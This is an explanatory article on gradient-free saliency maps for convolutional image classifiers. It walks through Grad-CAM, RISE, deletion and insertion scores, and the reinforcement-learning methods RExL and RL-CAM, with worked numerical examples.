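# Learning saliency maps for convolutional networks with reinforcement learning instead of gradients

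## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean to make one without gradients?

A saliency map is a grid of numbers laid over an image that shows how much each part mattered to an image classifier's answer. People usually view it as a heatmap, with red for the parts that mattered most. They make these maps because modern image classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a network called one photograph a dog and another a wolf.

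Most methods compute the map from gradients, the derivatives of the classifier's output. A few newer methods use reinforcement learning instead. They train a second network, called an agent, to pick out the important regions by trial and error, and the agent learns about the classifier only through its outputs. The main reinforcement learning methods are RExL (2021), RL-CAM (2023) and FEX (2024).

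### One photograph, one class

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested a classifier on a photograph that contains a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, and a tennis ball. The classifier was a convolutional network. Such a network takes in the picture as numbers (here 224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small learned filters across its input, and every filter yields a feature map: a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Early filters respond to edges and colours, later ones to things like dog faces. The last layers turn the feature maps into one score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

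$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, sorted into 1,000 classes. For the dog photograph, the network therefore outputs 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "pomeranian" and one for "tennis ball".

A saliency map for this photograph and the class "pomeranian" is a claim about which parts of the photograph led to the classifier's score for that class. If the map is red on the dog's face and blue on the ball, the claim is that the classifier relied on the face. The map doesn't necessarily mark where the dog is. If a classifier had learned to recognise Pomeranians by the sofas they sit on, an accurate map would be red on the sofa.

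The claim is hard to make precise. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes the map as a summary of where the classifier "looks", and notes that no single obvious metric measures its quality. The paper offers two tighter definitions. One is the smallest region that is enough, alone, for a confident classification, and the other is the smallest region whose removal prevents one. These regions can differ. The Pomeranian's muzzle alone might be enough for the classifier, but removing it might change little because the ears and fur remain. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a seal, the second region is much larger than the first.

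### The pixel gradient and Grad-CAM

The oldest of the gradient maps in common use comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a case where the answer is easy. Suppose the score were a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, where $I$ is the picture written out as one long list of pixel values. Then the size of each weight in $w$ would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like linear over all possible images, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

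$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| w_{ij,\text{colour}} \right|$$

For each pixel, the map $M$ takes the largest absolute derivative among the three colour values. Computing it takes a single backward pass (backpropagation), which applies the chain rule from the score back through the layers to the pixels. Networks are also trained with backpropagation, so this is fast and the software already exists. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the score $S_c$ rather than the probability $P_c$. When discussing a related technique in the same paper, they explain that they prefer the score because a change to the image can raise $P_c$ merely by lowering the scores of other classes. In the dog photograph, dimming the tennis ball could make "pomeranian" more probable without adding any evidence for a Pomeranian.

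A gradient measures how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel changed very slightly, such as a pixel on a dog's nose getting a little brighter. This doesn't quite tell most people what they want to know when they ask whether the nose mattered. A classifier can be so confident that small changes barely affect its score, and the gradient is then close to zero even on features whose removal would lower the score substantially. Another problem, described by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) in *Grad-CAM*, is that maps built from pixel gradients and their refinements show fine detail but hardly change with the class. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

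Their own method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass earlier, at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there still have a spatial layout, and they respond to whole object parts instead of edges. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in cell $(i,j)$. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average derivative of the class score over the map's $Z$ cells, and then adds up the feature maps with those weights:

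$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one feature map responds to furry faces and has weight 0.5 for "pomeranian", and another responds to round yellow things and has weight −0.3. In the cell over the dog's face, the first map has value 2 and the second has value 0, so the weighted sum is 1. In the cell over the ball, the values are 0 and 2, so the weighted sum is −0.6, which ReLU changes to 0. The ball therefore doesn't show up in the map for "pomeranian", though it presumably would in the map for "tennis ball".

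To do this, Grad-CAM has to read the feature maps out of the running network and differentiate the score with respect to them. An online service that accepts a photograph and returns probabilities allows neither. Its maps are also coarse. In VGG, a widely used family of classifiers, the last convolutional feature maps measure 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the photograph, and stretching the map to full size produces a smooth blob. The blob may sit on the Pomeranian's head, but it can't separate the ears from the muzzle. Sarkar, Babu and colleagues (2023) add in *RL-CAM* that a neuron deep in the network responds to a large area of the input, which makes it even harder to locate the evidence exactly.

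### Hiding part of the picture

A more direct approach is to cover part of the image and see how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the dog photograph and recorded the probability of "pomeranian" at every position. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". For most other positions of the square, the top answer stayed "pomeranian".

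This is perturbation, and in its simplest form the importance of a region $r$ is a subtraction:

$$\text{importance}(r) = P_c(\text{original image}) - P_c(\text{image with } r \text{ hidden})$$

The formula needs only queries, each of which is one run of the classifier on one image, and no access to the classifier's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, and sorts them by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which output it measures, and how it turns the measurements into a number for each feature. The grey-square method fills a region with a constant colour, measures the probability of one class, and removes one region at a time. Gradients also fit this framework, because they measure the effect of infinitesimal perturbations.

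Removing one region at a time can miss regions that matter. If either of the dog's ears is enough for the classifier, hiding just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. To detect that the ears matter, the mask (the record of which parts stay and which go) has to hide several regions at once.

The standard method that does so is RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*. It hides random combinations of regions, thousands of times, and asks of each pixel: how probable was "pomeranian", on average, when this pixel was visible? Call the random masks $M_1$ to $M_N$, each of them 1 where the picture stays and 0 where it goes black. With $p_i$ for the probability of "pomeranian" under mask $M_i$, and $v$ for the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

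$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{p_1 M_1(\lambda) + p_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + p_N M_N(\lambda)}{v N}$$

The saliency map is a weighted sum of $N$ random masks, where each mask's weight is the probability that the classifier gave to the picture with that mask applied.

An example with four masks shows how the formula works. Suppose the photograph has just two parts, face and ball, and each is visible half the time. The classifier gives "pomeranian" a probability of 0.8 with both visible, 0.9 with only the face, 0.1 with only the ball, and 0 with neither. The face gets (0.8 + 0.9) / (0.5 × 4) = 0.85 and the ball gets (0.8 + 0.1) / (0.5 × 4) = 0.45. The ball's score equals the average probability over all four masks, which is what any irrelevant pixel would get. Since irrelevant pixels don't score zero, only the differences between scores within a RISE map are meaningful.

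For the real masks, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each equally likely, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph, and cut out a full-size piece at a random offset. The enlarged masks have soft edges, so they dim some parts of the picture instead of blacking them out. Switching each of the 50,176 pixels on or off independently would give an enormous number of possible masks, and the speckled pictures could change the classifier's score for reasons unrelated to the dog. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet-50.

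This takes many queries for a single image, and the maps are still sometimes noisy because even 8,000 masks are a small sample. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that choosing fewer masks intelligently might reduce the computation, but left this for future work. Abir Das, one of the three researchers, also co-authored RExL.

### Deletion and insertion scores

*RISE* also introduced the two scores that most of the later work uses. Both rank the pixels in a finished map by importance and check the ranking against the classifier.

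For the deletion score, the computer removes pixels from the photograph, starting with the most important according to the map, and tracks the probability of the class. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map is right, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, the computer starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise sharply early on, so a larger area is better.

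Take two maps of the dog photograph, one that ranks the face first and one that ranks the background first, with made-up probabilities of "pomeranian" at five points along the way:

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, face first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.225 |
| Deletion, background first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.513 |
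| Insertion, face first | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.688 |
| Insertion, background first | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.438 |

The area is calculated under straight lines joining the points. For the first row, it is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.225, with the two end points counting half. The face-first map does better on both scores. Petsiuk and colleagues scored maps for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. RISE averaged 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM averaged 0.123 and 0.677.

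The choice of replacement for removed pixels matters. A classifier might label an oval patch of dog revealed on a plain grey canvas as a balloon, so insertion starts from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted areas with a constant colour instead.

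These scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the classifier used. Earlier evaluations usually measured localisation, which is how well the map overlaps the object as people outline it. In the pointing game, for instance, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box that a person drew around the dog. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this penalises a correct map whenever the classifier relies on something outside the box. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map has to include the road. Eight years later, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the two curves to judge its maps, both on classifiers and on models that answer questions about images.

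### Which region should go next?

The deletion score is computed from a sequence of removals, so one way to get a good saliency map is to search for a good sequence. *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (Agarwal, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with a method called RExL. The search is large even if the dog photograph is cut into only a 4 by 4 grid. There are 65,536 ways to choose which of the 16 squares to hide, and about 21 trillion orders in which to hide them all.

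Reinforcement learning is a set of techniques for training a learner, the *agent*, to make a series of choices using numerical feedback on how well it is doing. In the dog example, the agent's situation at any moment, the *state*, is the photograph with the squares hidden so far. An *action* is the choice of one more square to hide. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which could simply be the amount by which the probability of "pomeranian" just fell. An *episode* runs from the untouched photograph to the last hidden square.

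The agent's aim is to make the *return* as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that hiding the dog's muzzle lowers the probability by 0.10 and that whatever square comes next lowers it by another 0.10. Hiding the left eye lowers it by only 0.05, since the right eye is still visible, but then hiding the right eye lowers it by 0.60. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ counts only the next reward, so it hides the muzzle first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, starting with the muzzle is worth 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19 and starting with the left eye is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.59, so the agent starts with the eye. The same redundancy between features makes the sliding grey square fail.

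Suppose the reward is the drop in probability and the episode runs until all 16 squares are hidden. With a discount of exactly 1, the rewards add up to the same total in any order, so the agent has no reason to hide the face early. To give it a reason, either the discount must be below 1 or the reward must be defined differently.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in a given state. Here it is a neural network that takes in the partly hidden photograph and puts out 16 probabilities, one for each square. At first these are more or less arbitrary. The agent plays many episodes, and training makes the choices that led to high returns more probable and the others less so. With $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability it gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return, a common training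 rule follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\Big]$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average from that state. If hiding the face is better than expected, $A_t$ is positive, and the update makes the policy more likely to hide the face in similar pictures.

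### What "without gradients" covers

"Without gradients" means that the method uses no derivative of the classifier, with respect to either its input pixels or anything inside it. The derivative in the last formula is with respect to $\theta$, the agent's own weights. The classifier enters that formula only through $A_t$, as the probability returned by a query, so the method doesn't require knowing that the classifier is a neural network. The agent itself learns by ordinary gradient descent. The same is true of agents that learn to predict the return of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. Sarkar and colleagues call RL-CAM "gradient-free", which is true in this sense.

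*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024), which introduced FEX, includes a table of how many backward passes through the classifier each method needs. FEX and RISE need none, while Grad-CAM needs one. RISE involves no learning, so reinforcement learning is only one way to avoid using the classifier's gradients.

A method that avoids gradients can still need more than black-box access, which means being able to send in images and read the outputs but not see weights, activations or gradients. Score-CAM, for example, takes no derivatives but uses the classifier's feature maps as masks. The reinforcement-learning methods need only black-box access to compute their rewards, but the outputs must include probabilities. If a service returned only the label "pomeranian", the agent would get no useful feedback until the label changed.

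Researchers also use saliency maps to explain the behaviour of agents trained to play video games, a separate literature that *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines. Here, the agent instead makes the map, which explains an image classifier.

### Why anyone would want this

One reason to avoid gradients is that they require access to the classifier's internals. Agarwal and colleagues argue that methods that rely on these internals, or have to modify the classifier, do not always carry over from one design to another. Petsiuk and colleagues had earlier made the same argument for RISE, which does not have to be reimplemented for each network. Pan and colleagues argue that, in practice, the models people want explained are often closed or do not fit any standard design that has a fast method.

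The other motive is distrust of gradient maps. Sarkar and colleagues cite research on the unreliability of these maps, including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, some gradient-based methods failed randomisation tests, though plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Gu and colleagues, who explain classifiers by searching over masks without reinforcement learning, have a more basic objection. They write that gradient and activation maps take little computation but do not directly measure the causal relationship between regions of the input and the output.

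## How can an agent learn to hide an image region by region?

In RExL, the agent hides a photograph one square block at a time and learns to lower the class probability as quickly as it can. The saliency map comes from a record of which blocks the agent hid in one run, in what order, and how far the probability fell each time. Agarwal and colleagues presented the method in 2021 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. As far as they knew, nobody had used reinforcement learning to explain a model's decisions before.

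### The grid, the noise and the reward

The method divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 blocks measures 32 by 32. Each block can be either hidden or visible, so there are 2⁴⁹ possible masks, about 563 trillion.

The method hides a block by replacing it with random noise, drawing each pixel value uniformly from the range of possible intensities. The agent has 49 possible actions, one for each block. It can pick a block it has already hidden, but this wastes a step, because replacing noise with new noise rarely changes the probability much. An episode lasts 49 steps, just enough to hide the whole image. Shorter episodes would have saved computation, but Agarwal and colleagues worried that they would restrict the agent's exploration.

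After each step, the classifier runs on the altered picture, and the reward is minus the probability that it gives to the class. Write $p_0$ for the probability on the untouched photograph and $p_t$ for the probability after $t$ steps. RExL uses a discount factor of 1, so the return is a plain sum:

$$r_t = -p_t, \qquad G = -(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{49})$$

The reward is never positive. The best the agent can do is to push the probability close to zero early and keep it there.

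Unlike a reward for each drop in probability, this one makes the order matter even without discounting. With $\delta_t = p_{t-1} - p_t$ for the drop at step $t$, the return becomes

$$G = -49\,p_0 + 49\,\delta_1 + 48\,\delta_2 + \dots + 1\,\delta_{49}$$

A drop in probability at the first step counts 49 times because it also lowers the probability at every later step, while a drop at the last step counts only once. This gives the agent a reason to hide the important blocks first.

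Here is an example with only four blocks. The table follows the probability of "pomeranian" as two different orders hide the same photograph:

| Blocks hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.05 |
| Second order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.30 |

Both orders bring the probability down by 0.85 in the end. The first gets there sooner and earns 0.25 more.

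### Why the return is a deletion score

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the deletion score as the average probability over all the removal steps. If the steps are RExL's 49 blocks, this gives

$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{49}}{49} = -\frac{G}{49}$$

The four-block orders have deletion scores of 1.05 / 4 = 0.2625 and 1.30 / 4 = 0.325. Measuring the area under straight lines between the points adds the same 0.106 to both, because every order starts from the same photograph and ends with everything hidden. So with either version of the score, an agent that maximises its return minimises the deletion score of its own order on the grid.

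RExL's training goal is even closer to an older measure from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). To test a heatmap, Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform noise, most relevant first, and averaged how far the classifier's output had fallen below its starting value. That average rises exactly when RExL's return rises. They used noise so that a region would count as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Unlike RExL, they stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the picture.

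The final deletion score that Agarwal and colleagues report differs slightly from the one their agent learned to minimise. It comes from a test by Petsiuk and colleagues, which removes pixels instead of whole blocks and fills the gaps with a constant colour instead of noise. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, call the choice of replacement crucial in such tests. An agent could therefore learn an excellent order for replacing regions with noise and still do somewhat worse when the replacement is flat grey.

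The deletion score is a simple formula, but ordinary gradient descent can't optimize it because it depends on a map only through the ranking of its pixels. If a pixel's value changes slightly, the score stays exactly the same until two pixels swap places, and then it jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. Schinagl and colleagues instead replace the sorting step with a smooth approximation and train their explainer directly on the deletion and insertion scores. But their training has to send gradients back through the classifier, which RExL avoids.

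### The agent and the ACER algorithm

The agent has two parts. A ResNet-50 with frozen weights, already trained to classify photographs from the same collection, turns the partly hidden picture into a list of features. A small network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, learns to choose blocks by turning those features into 49 probabilities, one for each block.

Agarwal and colleagues write that the agent can use any good feature extractor, whichever classifier it has to explain. But in some of their experiments, the extractor seems to be the classifier itself. For PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, they took both the classifier and the agent's feature extractor, each a ResNet-50, from the same published set of models. If these are the same network, the agent in those experiments uses the classifier's internal features, though still not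 its gradients.

The small network learns with an algorithm called ACER, short for actor-critic with experience replay. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (Wang, Bapst and colleagues, 2016) introduced the algorithm and tested it on Atari video games and simulated control tasks. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Averaging $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's action probabilities gives $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$. The advantage of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

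In the four-block example, suppose the policy starts each order with probability 0.5 and then follows the table. An accurate critic would estimate $Q$ as −1.05 for the first block of the first order and −1.30 for the first block of the second. $V$ is then −1.175, so the advantages are +0.125 and −0.125, and the update makes the first order more likely. Without a critic, training would have to evaluate the first choice using each episode's total return, which in RExL also depends on 48 other choices and a lot of random noise.

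With experience replay, the algorithm stores past steps and learns from them again. This is useful here because each new step requires running the classifier. The software that Agarwal and colleagues used defaults to about four updates from stored steps for each update from new ones, according to Stable Baselines' documentation page *ACER*.

Stored steps come from an older version of the policy, so ACER has to correct for the difference. It weights each stored action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy hid the dog's muzzle with probability 0.05 and the current one would do so with probability 0.60, the weight is 12. Very large weights make training unstable, so ACER caps them, by default at 10, and adds a term to make up for what the cap removes.

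ACER computes the critic's targets with a procedure called Retrace, which works backwards through a stored sequence and combines the rewards the agent received with the critic's own estimates. It relies less on the stored rewards where the current policy would have acted differently. Finally, to keep the policy from changing too abruptly, ACER keeps a running average of past policies and shrinks any update that would move the new policy too far from that average.

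Agarwal and colleagues kept most of the default settings, but their changes included raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 1 and collecting 490 steps for each update, equal to ten full episodes.

### One agent for a dataset, a class or an image

RExL has three variants, which differ in what the agent trains on. The dataset-specific agent trains on the whole training set and explains every class. It also receives the class to explain as an input, encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of that class. It needs this input because a photograph of a dog and a ball calls for hiding regions in a different order depending on which one it is explaining.

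A class-specific agent trains only on images of one class. Agarwal and colleagues trained 20 of these agents for VOC 2007, one per class. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they trained agents only for the ten classes that the classifiers recognise most accurately. Each class-specific agent trained for 2 million steps, compared with 10 million for a dataset-specific agent.

The image-specific agent trains on the photograph it has to explain. It only needs to learn a good order for hiding that photograph's regions, without learning anything general about the kind of object shown, so it is closer to a search than to a trained explainer. Agarwal and colleagues consider its maps the best of the three, but training it for every test image would take too long, so they show a few examples and give no average scores.

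Class-specific agents scored better than the dataset-specific agent on VOC 2007. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the deletion score improved from 0.243 to 0.216 and the insertion score from 0.755 to 0.777. With VGG16, deletion improved from 0.342 to 0.292 and insertion from 0.755 to 0.778. One plausible reason is that a class-specific agent can use its whole small network to learn a single class.

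### From a sequence of drops to a map

The trained agent explains a new photograph by going through one episode. Agarwal and colleagues call the result deterministic because the policy no longer chooses at random. But the noise is still random, so two runs on the same photograph can differ a little unless the software reuses the same noise. Samek and colleagues repeated their block-removal test ten times to average out this kind of variation.

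The obvious weight for a block is the drop in probability at the moment when the agent hid it. But some blocks matter mainly because hiding them makes later drops possible, like the first of two eyes. RExL therefore gives a block a share of the later drops too. The block hidden at step $t$ gets the weight

$$w_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \lambda^{\,i-t}\, \delta_i$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\lambda$, which Agarwal and colleagues call the cumulating factor, lies between 0 and 1. The method then scales the weights so that they sum to 1 and smooths the 7 by 7 grid into a full-size map.

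The RExL paper has $\delta_t$ where this formula has $\delta_i$, which looks like a slip. The paper describes $\lambda$ as giving earlier removals credit for later drops, and this requires the index $i$. With $\delta_t$, the sum would only multiply a block's own drop by a constant, so a block whose removal changed nothing at the time would get zero however large $\lambda$ was. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), a standard reference on estimating advantages, uses a sum of the same form that includes the later terms, as RExL's description requires.

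At $\lambda = 0$, each block gets exactly its own drop. At $\lambda = 1$, the setting that Agarwal and colleagues use for their main results, almost everything cancels:

$$w_t = (p_{t-1} - p_t) + (p_t - p_{t+1}) + \dots + (p_{T-1} - p_T) = p_{t-1} - p_T$$

A block's weight is the probability just before its removal minus the final probability. For the two four-block orders, the weights before scaling are:

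| Block hidden | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| First order, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Second order, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second order, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

At $\lambda = 1$, $p_t$ drops out of the formula, so the effect of hiding block $t$ doesn't enter its weight separately. The first block gets 0.85 in both orders, although hiding it lowered the probability by 0.30 in one and by only 0.05 in the other. If a badly trained agent started with an empty corner of the sky, that corner would also get 0.85 and would be the reddest part of the map. The map therefore mostly records the order of removal, and its quality depends on how well the policy chose that order.

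The weights are imperfect. Sometimes the probability rises when the agent hides a block, perhaps because the block contained a distracting second object. The next block then gets a higher weight than the one before it. Once the probability nears its final value, the remaining blocks all get weights near zero, and their order depends largely on chance.

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) solves the same problem for a method that finds its order by direct search. It also lowers the score from one region to the next by the change in the classifier's response, but it uses the absolute value of that change, so a later region can never score higher than an earlier one.

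### What happens when λ changes

Agarwal and colleagues ran the dataset-specific agent on VOC 2007 with four values of $\lambda$. All rows of this table use the same agent and the same ResNet-50 classifier, and differ only in the map-making step.

| $\lambda$ | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.785 |
| 0.7 | 0.266 | 0.769 |
| 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.765 |
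| 1 | 0.243 | 0.755 |

Raising $\lambda$ improves deletion and worsens insertion at every step. The same pattern holds for VGG16, where deletion falls from 0.362 to 0.342 and insertion falls from 0.783 to 0.755.

The cancellation above explains the deletion column. Only the ranking of the pixels affects the score, so $\lambda$ matters only through how it orders the blocks. At $\lambda = 1$, the map ranks them in nearly the order in which the agent hid them, and the agent was trained to find an order with a low deletion score. At $\lambda = 0$, the map re-sorts the blocks by their individual drops, giving an order the agent never tried.

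That second sorting would do no harm if each block contributed a fixed amount to the probability, regardless of what else was visible. Hama and colleagues show that sorting by the individual changes gives the best possible curve for such additive functions, so $\lambda = 0$ would match or improve on the agent's own order. But $\lambda = 0$ did clearly worse on deletion in the experiment, which suggests that the effect of hiding a block depends a good deal on which blocks the agent has already hidden.

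Saturation could be one reason for this. Suppose the classifier adds up evidence into a score $s$ and reports the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score starts at 6, and three blocks contribute 4, 3 and 2 to it. Hiding them in that order takes the probability from 0.998 to 0.881, 0.269 and 0.047, so the drops are 0.12, 0.61 and 0.22. The strongest block has the smallest drop because the probability changes little when the score is high, so $\lambda = 0$ would rank it last.

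But saturation alone can't explain the insertion column. For this kind of classifier, the order 4, 3, 2 is also best for insertion, so $\lambda = 1$ should do best on both scores.

Redundancy between blocks can explain both columns. Take another photograph of a dog, in which either ear is nearly enough for the classifier, the muzzle helps a bit and the background hardly matters. The agent does best by hiding both ears first, and the probability follows the second order in the earlier table: 0.85, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05. At $\lambda = 1$, the map ranks the blocks as ear, ear, muzzle, background. At $\lambda = 0$, the second ear comes first with 0.55 and the muzzle follows with 0.20, while the first ear ties with the background at 0.05. Here are made-up probabilities for the two rankings, with the tie going to the ear and ignoring the difference between noise and blur:

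| Ranking | Hiding blocks one by one | Average | Revealing blocks one by one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, ear, muzzle, background ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.85, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.745 |
| Ear, muzzle, ear, background ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.85, 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.55, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.783 |

To make the classifier fail, the agent has to hide both ears, so both should come early in the ranking. To make it succeed, one ear is enough, and it's better to reveal the muzzle next than the other ear. Moving the second ear later in the ranking therefore helps insertion but hurts deletion.

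Agarwal and colleagues explain the insertion result differently. They suggest that the agent's early actions remove the features that separate similar classes, and that its later actions remove the larger parts of the object. Part of a dog's face may be all that distinguishes one breed from another, so hiding it confuses the classifier, but showing only that part on a blank canvas isn't enough to identify the breed. Smaller values of $\lambda$ give relatively more credit to the later actions, which would raise the insertion score. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them. A further test could hide pairs of blocks together and measure how often the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops.

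In either case, the agent gets no practice at insertion. Near the end of a training episode, the only blocks still visible are the ones it ranks lowest, so it never sees an image that shows just its top few choices. Agarwal and colleagues propose training an agent to start from a blank image and rewarding it for revealing the right regions, but they leave that for future work.

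## How can an agent find the regions whose distortion changes the classifier's answer?

Like RExL, RL-CAM alters a photograph step by step and checks the classifier's output after each step, but it adds only slight noise and stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the photograph. The map is the set of places where the altered photograph differs from the original. Sarkar and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Enterprise presented the method at a 2023 workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference. They developed it from their software for making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

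RExL used reinforcement learning for explainability two years before RL-CAM. RL-CAM's developers don't cite it, and wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first such use. The name RL-CAM is also a little misleading, because the method doesn't use the classifier's feature maps. CAM stands for class activation map, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of such a map as a weighted sum of those feature maps, as in Grad-CAM.

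Each step of the method has four parts:

1. Add slight noise to every small patch of the picture in turn, and measure how far the probability of the true class moves. Do the same for restoring patches that already have noise.
2. Rank the patches by these measurements.
3. Let the agent decide how many of the top-ranked patches get noise and how many noisy ones get their original pixels back.
4. Run the classifier on the new picture. If its answer is still correct, start again.

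The loop ends when the classifier gives a wrong answer or after 3,500 steps. A clean-up pass then removes any noise that the wrong answer doesn't depend on.

### Probing every patch

The patches measure 2 by 2 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 12,544 of them, compared with RExL's 49 blocks. To get a separate number for each patch without gradients, the method has to run the classifier once per patch. Each step therefore takes more than 12,000 queries, although a graphics processor can run many of them at once.

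The noise is Gaussian, meaning that the changes follow a bell curve around zero. Sarkar and colleagues keep it weak so that later steps can add more in small amounts. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) settled on a variance of 0.005 for pixel values from 0 to 1. A typical change is about 0.07, or 7% of the range. Unlike RExL's noise, which wipes out whatever was in a block, this noise leaves the dog's nose plainly visible.

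With noise this weak, the probe measures something close to a gradient. A patch has 12 colour values (four pixels in three colours). Write $g_1$ to $g_{12}$ for the derivatives of the true class's probability with respect to those values, and $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_{12}$ for the noise. The change in probability is then approximately

$$\Delta P \approx g_1\varepsilon_1 + g_2\varepsilon_2 + \dots + g_{12}\varepsilon_{12}$$

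RL-CAM doesn't need access to the derivatives, but it ranks patches by a quantity that depends on them. Like a gradient, it therefore measures what Eshghi and colleagues call local sensitivity. If the classifier is very confident, the Pomeranian's face can rank low in the first round even though covering it would change the answer.

The direction of the noise also affects the ranking. Suppose two patches on the dog's nose are equally important, but brightening one lowers the probability of "pomeranian" and brightening the other raises it. If the noise brightens both, the first patch ranks near the top and the second near the bottom. A different noise pattern in a later round could reverse them. A single round therefore gives only a rough ranking, but some of this randomness should average out over the loop's many rounds.

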